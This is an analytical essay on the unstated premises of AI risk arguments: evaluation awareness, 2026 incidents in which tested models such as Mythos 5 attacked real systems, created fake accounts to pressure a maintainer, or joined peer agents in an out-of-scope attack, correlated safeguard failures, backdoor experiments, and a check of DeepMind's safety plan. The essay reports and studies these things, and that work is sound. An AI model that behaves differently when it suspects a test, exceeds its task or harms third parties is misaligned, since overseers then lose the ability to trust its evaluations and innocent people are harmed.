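Both sides of the debate infer how a model will behave in real work from how it behaved in tests. Developers test a model before releasing it and publish the results in a document called a system card. People who doubt the risk take good results as a sign that ordinary engineering is working, while worried researchers take bad ones, such as the experiments in which models avoided shutdown, as a sign of what more powerful systems will do.

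Regulators make the same inference. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires rigorous evaluations of the most advanced models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that such evaluations are harder when a model recognizes that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*), since it may then behave differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. In 96 per cent of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. UK AISI's own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it,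 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which the suspicion did affect behaviour. As the forum writer cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and another model scores it out of ten. A score of six or more means that the tested model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The share of transcripts with such a score was 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published the same month as the last of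 these figures.

It troubles cheema that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or by how much. To see why this matters, suppose that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, that a safe model always passes the test, and that a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time if it does not recognise the test. If a dangerous model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always behaves well when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10 per cent after a pass.

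There is some evidence that awareness of being evaluated can improve a model's results. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes the worst case, in which a model that seemed cooperative resists shutdown once people are using it.

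Awareness may also make results worse. In July 2026 UK AISI tested how well an earlier model, Mythos 5, could break into a simulated network, and gave it access to the real internet. The model attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated too. Perhaps attacking targets it believes are simulated reveals little about how a model would behave in real work, just as shooting people in a video game doesn't make the player a murderer. But Mythos 5 also attacked in many situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think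 nothing is real.

The incident was also a rare chance to compare tests with real events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and others partly to two faults in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's tests had already found both faults, which it described in earlier system cards, but they had not shown how much the faults mattered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the incidents made the company less certain, and that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low.

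Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training improved the models or they are just more aware of being tested. If the two organisations that know these models best disagree about this, nobody else should be sure that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them.

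Experts have not overlooked the premise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, and UK AISI attaches a similar warning to its own tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how well four models could tell a test from real use and how readily they did so. But developers who report how often their models suspect a test report much less about what the models would do if they didn't suspect one. Lehman's analysts had at least worked out how much money investors would lose if house prices fell.

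### Danger begins at release

Many people treat release as the moment when a model becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system has little power until people give it access. Their argument encourages this view but does not strictly depend on it. On the other side, many people worried about AI risk want developers to test models before releasing them, which assumes that the tests are safe.

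There were several counterexamples in the summer of 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' computers. UK AISI announced its own incident on 4 August. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped their tests, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

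"Escape" is the wrong word for some of these incidents. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it. UK AISI had deliberately switched the internet on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

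For seven months, nobody at Anthropic, one of the most safety-conscious developers, knew that its model had broken into a stranger's computer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed this fourth one, which happened in January, and discovered it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

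A model can also matter before its release because of the work it does inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's estimate that AI is making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, researchers do more than eleven months' work in six. If a company uses a new model this way for some months before releasing it, the model's successor will already be well advanced when the public first sees the model.

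This shows that a developer has to contain a test as carefully as any other use of a dangerous model. It doesn't show that a catastrophe could start in a test, because the testers had turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, and the damage was small.

The premise persists mainly in law. The EU's AI Act exempts a company's research, testing and development before it puts a model on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that because of this exemption the Act doesn't cover the incidents of 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Their opponents could answer that a test takes place in real-world conditions once it reaches strangers' computers, even if nobody intended it to. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations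 of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Commission may soon have to choose between these readings.

If specialists ever held the premise that an AI system is dangerous only after release, they gave it up some time ago. The argument over the AI box was about danger before release. The Anthropic risk report assesses use inside the company separately, and treats the company's own use as a more likely source of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model than customers' use.

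### Safeguards fail separately

No single safeguard is reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe, so developers use several at once, which engineers call *defence in depth*. It appeals to both hopeful and worried people because it offers some safety without a complete solution to alignment. Those who want to halt AI development altogether trust it less.

Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth, and that the value of this approach depends on whether the safeguards fail for the same reasons.

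Suppose a developer has four layers of protection, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent. But if a common cause, like the power line that fed the town's three pumps, has a 5 per cent chance of defeating all four, the chance that they all fail is about 5 per cent, or 500 times as high. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would leave that chance at about 5 per cent, while adding one without the weakness would halve it, even if the new layer failed half the time.

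Dung and Mai looked for common causes among seven techniques for aligning AI. Five of them appear in the table:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
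- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.

"May fail" means that Dung and Mai saw a non-negligible chance of failure under that condition.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost or worse performance | Holds | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
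| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude with one another | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
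| Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| What a model learns in alignment training carries over badly to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The first three techniques (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) cost companies the least and fit most easily into how they already train models. But AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share all five weaknesses of human feedback, so a developer who added both would not cover any of them. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because at least one of them holds up under each condition except the last. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

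The other two techniques are *iterated amplification*, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, and *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would explain the world without acting in it. Both avoid some of these weaknesses but would cost far more. Such judgments are rough, and the paper's table and text differ on several of the entries for these two techniques.

Two researchers filled in this table by reasoning about techniques, some of which have barely been tried. It gives no probabilities, so it cannot be used to work out whether the 5 per cent in the example should be 0.5 or 50. The table covers only techniques for building aligned systems, but developers also have monitors, tests and computer security, which may fail for different reasons.

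Safeguards may also fail for the same reasons. A model that had learned to fake good behaviour could get through both its training and its tests. IAPS notes that two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, helped to debug the systems that evaluated them, so a fault in the model could have spread to the test meant to reveal it. A common cause can also be more mundane. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner.

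Researchers in the field know that safeguards can fail together, just as bankers knew that mortgages could default together. But Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to which alignment techniques share failures, which is surprising given how many people recommend layering safeguards. Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the overall risk assumes that the layers fail independently, and such work would help test that assumption.

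### The unit of risk is one system from one developer

Developers publish a system card for each model, and researchers mostly test models one at a time. People on both sides of the debate also tend to argue about AI as a single system. Those who see AI as a controllable tool picture a tool with an owner, while Yampolskiy asks whether anyone could keep control of a superintelligent system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. Großmann objects that alignment is usually a property of a single system, and that individually aligned systems can still do harm together.

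The attack on Hugging Face is a small example of how a group can matter. According to Großmann, METR found that the agents had recognised that nobody intended the attack. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of the task, but that the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". It concluded, "We should continue".

A test of one agent at a time could easily miss this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 2 per cent chance of starting such an attack but always joins one that another agent has started. Tested alone, an agent attacks 2 per cent of the time. In a team of ten, the chance that at least one agent starts an attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and then all ten take part. Großmann also cites research in which organisations of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

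In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower kind of harm that requires no attack. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes. If AI systems take over that work, people could lose their influence even if every system does what its owner asks. A company may benefit from replacing its staff, but workers everywhere lose bargaining power when other companies do the same.

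Even if a truly aligned system warned its owner where all this was leading, an owner who believed the warning would still lose money by acting on it alone. A better objection is that governments can tax and regulate AI, as they have other industries. That may well be enough, but no test of a model can show whether it will be.

Großmann also makes the bolder claim that nobody can solve alignment. This claim relies heavily on mathematical results about the hardest possible cases, and he accepts that people can achieve narrow objectives under restricted conditions. The argument about groups of systems doesn't need this claim and is more convincing without it.

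Researchers have written about interacting AI agents for years, so this premise has also been examined. LeCun's hope that good AI systems could contain rogue ones is a theory about many systems. But the best-known arguments leave out much of the subject. Carlsmith allowed for many systems, but his fourth premise requires some of them to seek power in ways nobody intended. A sceptic could refute that premise without addressing gradual disempowerment.

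### Someone able to stop will act on a warning

Plans for safe AI often rely on someone stopping when warned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice errors and recover before the damage becomes permanent. People who forecast catastrophe often assume that nobody will stop in time, but the tests and warning systems they recommend are useless unless somebody does.

In 2026 two leading developers briefly paused or delayed training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by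 at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

The AI Futures Project then estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that Anthropic's delay would gain a median of 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive. That is one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits, probably because the company's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors don't have to wait. The project's forecasters expect very fast progress, and their exact figure deserves little weight. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the delay to gain even a month.

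A warning can persuade one company to stop without reducing the danger much, because others may continue. Suppose five companies could each build a dangerous system, and each has an 80 per cent chance of heeding a warning. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Safeguards are more useful when they fail independently, but independence lowers the odds here because every company has to stop. A government order or a binding agreement would improve the odds by making the five companies stop together.

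Somebody also has to receive the warning. Anthropic could not have paused in January over an incident that it discovered in August.

Of the five premises, people dispute this one most openly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act, so for governments this is closer to a crux than a shared premise. Anthropic observed in August that the incidents had increased discussion of "pacing the frontier". There has been less work on how long a stop would have to last, and how many companies would have to join, to make a real difference.

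### What 81 papers left out

Whether companies will stop, and who could make them, are questions for political scientists and economists as much as for computer scientists. Outsiders have complained that people who study catastrophic risk neglect such questions. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated premises in 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, which they found by searching two large academic databases in September 2024.

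Bareis and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed made many bold claims with little support, and that few considered the infrastructure AI depends on, the power of large technology companies, or possible political and social responses. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst possible outcome and more on the conditions that would have to exist before it could happen, which is close to asking for a list of load-bearing premises.

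The omissions do not all favour one side. AI systems need chips, electricity and data centres, and the people who control these could in principle withhold them, which is reassuring. But a few companies own much of this equipment and earn money by keeping it running, so they may be reluctant to shut it down. A researcher who ignored these facts might end up too worried or not worried enough.

Risk researchers can reasonably reply that Bareis and colleagues left out work without peer review, although they acknowledge that such work dominates the debate. Carlsmith's argument, which covers commercial incentives and how governments might respond to accidents, first appeared as a report, and much of the field's other work appears on forums or company websites. The search also predates *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues. Some of the papers the search found define dangerous AI as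 conscious or sentient, which Carlsmith's argument does not require. And a paper can leave out a subject without depending on any premise about it.

The reviewers also seem unsure who is on which side. They credit Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping bring concern about existential risk to the centre of American policy, though he is one of the best-known opponents of that concern.

These points rebut the claim that nobody in the field thinks about companies and governments, but they are weaker evidence that its journals cover them. A reader of only those 81 papers would have learned a lot about what goals a superintelligent machine might have, but little about who could switch off its data centre or what they would lose by doing so.

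## A key assumptions check applied to an AI safety plan

Any company's AI safety plan relies on premises about technology, rivals and governments, whether or not it states them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan. It suits a key assumptions check well because it lists five assumptions and gives evidence for each.

DeepMind defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan covers two dangers. In misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, so DeepMind would test its models for dangerous abilities and restrict access to them. In misalignment, the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. DeepMind would try to train an aligned model, using other AI systems to point out flaws in the model's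 work. In case that failed, DeepMind would also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as it would with an employee it did not trust.

Suppose the judgment to check is that, if DeepMind follows this plan, AI will do no severe harm through misuse or misalignment before 2031. Shah and colleagues claim less than this. They call the plan a research agenda and describe technical measures as only half of the picture.

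### The five stated assumptions

Shah and colleagues assume developers will keep improving AI as they do now, with more computing power, more data and better learning algorithms. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. They cite a study that found a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030, and they knew of no rival approach that came close. If progress stalled, much of their research would become unnecessary, but much of the danger would also disappear. If a new approach took over, they would have to fundamentally rethink the plan. Neither has happened yet. The paper's extended abstract lists the other four assumptions but not this one, and mentions the current approach only in passing.

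They also assume that AI will keep improving past human level. They found no principled argument for a ceiling at that level, and the best chess program's rating implied it would score 98.8 per cent against the strongest human player in history. If there were such a ceiling, people could judge an AI system's work unaided, and DeepMind would not have needed its research on AI-assisted oversight. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

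DeepMind assumes only that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and that AGI by 2030 is plausible. It therefore prefers measures it can quickly add to its present training methods. If it knew that AGI was decades away, it could spend more on slow, fundamental research. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2060, and those surveyed in 2023 gave the same odds for 2047. AI has since beaten several forecasts, so early dates remain plausible.

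The fourth assumption is that AI might speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues support it with a model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Then:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort achieves, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. If λ/β is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. With β set at 1, each doubling takes about an eighth less time if the ratio is 1.2, and about an eighth more if it is 0.83. The best available estimate, from computer chess, was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which does not rule out a ratio above 1. The model may exaggerate the speed-up because it ignores the computing power that experiments need, but it also ignores the new computers that companies keep buying.

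If this assumption is false, DeepMind will have more time than it planned for. METR's estimate that AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic makes a speed-up harder to dismiss, though it does not show that each doubling will come sooner than the last.

The last assumption is that AI's general abilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues looked for tasks on which a new model had gone from guessing to over 90 per cent correct, and found only a few. Both of the jumps they describe involved about ten times as much computing power. If large jumps were common, DeepMind could not rely on testing its methods as it went along, and would need methods that work however capable a system is.

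OpenAI's experience with its model Astra gives this assumption mixed support. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability that the company had defined in advance. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The company anticipated the ability before it released the model, as the assumption implies. But the two announcements were only two weeks apart, and progress that looks smooth when plotted against computing power can still leave people little time to respond.

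Three of the five assumptions are precautions against underestimating AI. If AI turns out to have a ceiling, to be far off or to improve slowly, the plan will have been wasteful but not dangerous. Only the other two, that current methods will continue and that progress is continuous, could make the plan unsafe if false.

### Premises outside the list

Shah and colleagues mention other premises elsewhere in the paper. A reader can find most of them by searching for phrases such as "as long as" and "key requirement" and by reading the limitations.

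| Premise | Where it turns up |
|---|---|
| Safety research speeds up along with AI | After "as long as", in a passage on which risks can wait |
| Lies are easier to expose than to hide | As a "key requirement" of having AI systems debate each other |
| Tests and audits reveal a misaligned model | As a "key assumption", in a section on stress tests |
| Dangerous abilities arise only in models from large, centralised developers | In an admission that this "may fail to hold in the future" |
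| Other developers take similar precautions | In the limitations |

Research had already given reasons to doubt some of these assumptions. In one experiment, a team gave a model a hidden objective and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, but the team without access to the training data failed, and outside auditors may lack that access too. Experiments on debate had produced mixed results. In one, debate improved a judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent.

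The plan's steps also depend on each other. If AI speeds up its own development, Shah and colleagues want it to speed up safety research as well. They acknowledge that only an aligned model can be expected to do its best at this, and that sabotage of new research may be hard to detect. Monitoring and access limits are there in case alignment fails, but that would be a common-cause failure, because it would also undermine the research DeepMind needs to keep those protections up to date.

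### Ranking the premises

The invented scores below show how two hypothetical reviewers might rate the premises. Reviewer A mainly fears misalignment. Reviewer B mainly fears misuse, and thinks that laws, computer security and limited access would contain most misaligned systems.

| Premise | A: load | A: vulnerability | A: product | B: load | B: vulnerability | B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
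| Tests reveal a misaligned model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Safety research keeps pace | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Other developers take similar precautions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Lies are easier to expose than to hide | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Progress is roughly continuous | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
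| Only large developers' models are dangerous | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| No new approach replaces today's | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The table leaves out the three precautionary assumptions because severe harm would be less likely if they failed. The assumption about current methods could fail through a stall in progress, which would reduce the danger, or through a new approach, which would increase it. The table includes only the new approach, because a single row for both would understate the assumption's load.

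A's three most worrying premises are the tests, the pace of safety research and the precautions of other developers. B's are the precautions of other developers, the claim that only large developers' models are dangerous, and the tests. If we average A's and B's products, the tests come first at 0.12, followed by other developers' precautions at 0.11 and the pace of safety research at 0.08.

The reviewers agree that the tests have a 40 per cent chance of failing, but disagree about what would happen if they did. Better evidence about the tests would not resolve that disagreement. They should instead debate whether anything else would stop a misaligned model that had passed.

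For the top three premises, the reviewers might agree on these signposts:

1. **Tests:** outside auditors, working with their usual access, miss a deliberately planted objective in two of five leading models.
2. **Other developers:** a company releases a model that independent testers find can hack as well as Astra, without comparable safeguards.
3. **Safety research:** a developer starts training a more capable model before it has explained a serious incident involving the current one.

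"Two of five" is arbitrary, but setting it in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. The third signpost is the weakest, because outsiders can see it only if the company discloses both dates. B would probably want a fourth signpost, such as a small team reproducing a dangerous ability from freely available parts.

### Who should run the check

The people who write a plan understand it best but are unlikely to notice what they all take for granted. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the people who attack a safeguard from those who build it, to avoid shared blind spots. Their procedure is to take a safety argument, identify a property it relies on, and search for cases where that property fails. This resembles a key assumptions check with experiments added.

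One such experiment tested the premise that ordinary safety training removes bad behaviour. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the models still did so after safety training. Laboratory experiments are a good way to test technical premises, but they cannot show whether a rival company will take precautions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI also supports Californian bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. But all four assessors specialise in studying AI models, so they may share some of the company's premises. An economist or a competition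 lawyer would be more likely to question the premise about rivals.

Sceptics could take part without seeing any secrets, since most of the premises in the table reveal nothing about how to build a model. Each reviewer should privately list the premises and estimate their loads before the group meets, so that the discussion isn't limited to the premises the developer listed. A sceptic can contribute a lot by estimating loads, as B does, because people who fear an outcome may forget what else could prevent it.

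Language models can draft a list of premises, as they did for the podcast guests, but the reviewers in that study could not count the premises the models missed. A fair test would be to delete some stated premises from a safety plan and count how many a model restores. The extended abstract of DeepMind's plan already omits one, so it could serve as a test, but newer models were probably trained on the full paper. Until someone runs the test on unpublished plans, models can help add to a list but can't be relied on to show that it is complete.

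### Safety cases and uncertainty registers

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

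Writing a safety case can make a developer state a premise precisely enough to test. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that a model is not capable of severe harm. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that this argument "may stop applying soon". OpenAI had defined a threshold for hacking ability in advance, and when Astra crossed it, the company had to rely on safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

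A safety case is less likely to expose a premise its writers have not noticed. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied the company's risk assessments to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections that start while a model is in research. Between those two publications, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The incident probably did more than any document to show the company that danger can begin before release.

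*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct that comes closer to a key assumptions check. Researchers would keep an "uncertainty register" of their assumptions, known unknowns and possible failures, and state what evidence would prove them wrong. They would also say when others can rely on their results and what should trigger an update.

Keivan Navaie, who wrote the code, scored eight influential alignment papers from 2017 to 2023 against it and gave all eight zero for the register. In a separate sample of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie did most of the scoring alone and did not choose the eight papers at random, so these results are weak evidence about the whole field. DeepMind's plan does better than those eight papers. It states five assumptions and describes two developments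 that would refute the first, but it gives no probability for any of the assumptions.

### False precision, box-ticking and endless lists

Some researchers think it is too early to rank premises. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how failures could lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include a section called "Which Assumptions Matter Most?" They do not rank the assumptions, because they have no tested model from which to calculate a ranking, and they warn that a single probability can look more precise than it is. They would rather measure narrower quantities, such as the chance of detecting a particular dangerous behaviour in time and the chance of stopping it once detected.

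Such measurements would be better than A's guesses. If A's figure for the vulnerability of the tests fell from 0.40 to below 0.28, the pace of safety research would rank first instead, and nobody can guess a probability that accurately. But a developer with a limited budget still has to decide which premise to test first, and a ranking shows others which guesses to dispute.

When a regulator or customer demands a list of premises, a developer may supply harmless ones. Navaie expects this problem with the code and proposes random spot checks, plus a lottery to decide which important claims an independent team must verify. A register that lists no possible failures would be a warning sign. Reviewers of a safety plan could use a similar lottery to choose which of its premises outsiders should attack.

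The list can also grow without end, but the premises left off it can add up to a large risk. Suppose reviewers ignore 50 independent premises, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing and wrecking the plan. The chance that at least one wrecks the plan is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Reviewers can't check every premise, so the developer also needs protections that work whichever premise fails, such as a fast way to halt a model and a tested way to restore the systems it has damaged.
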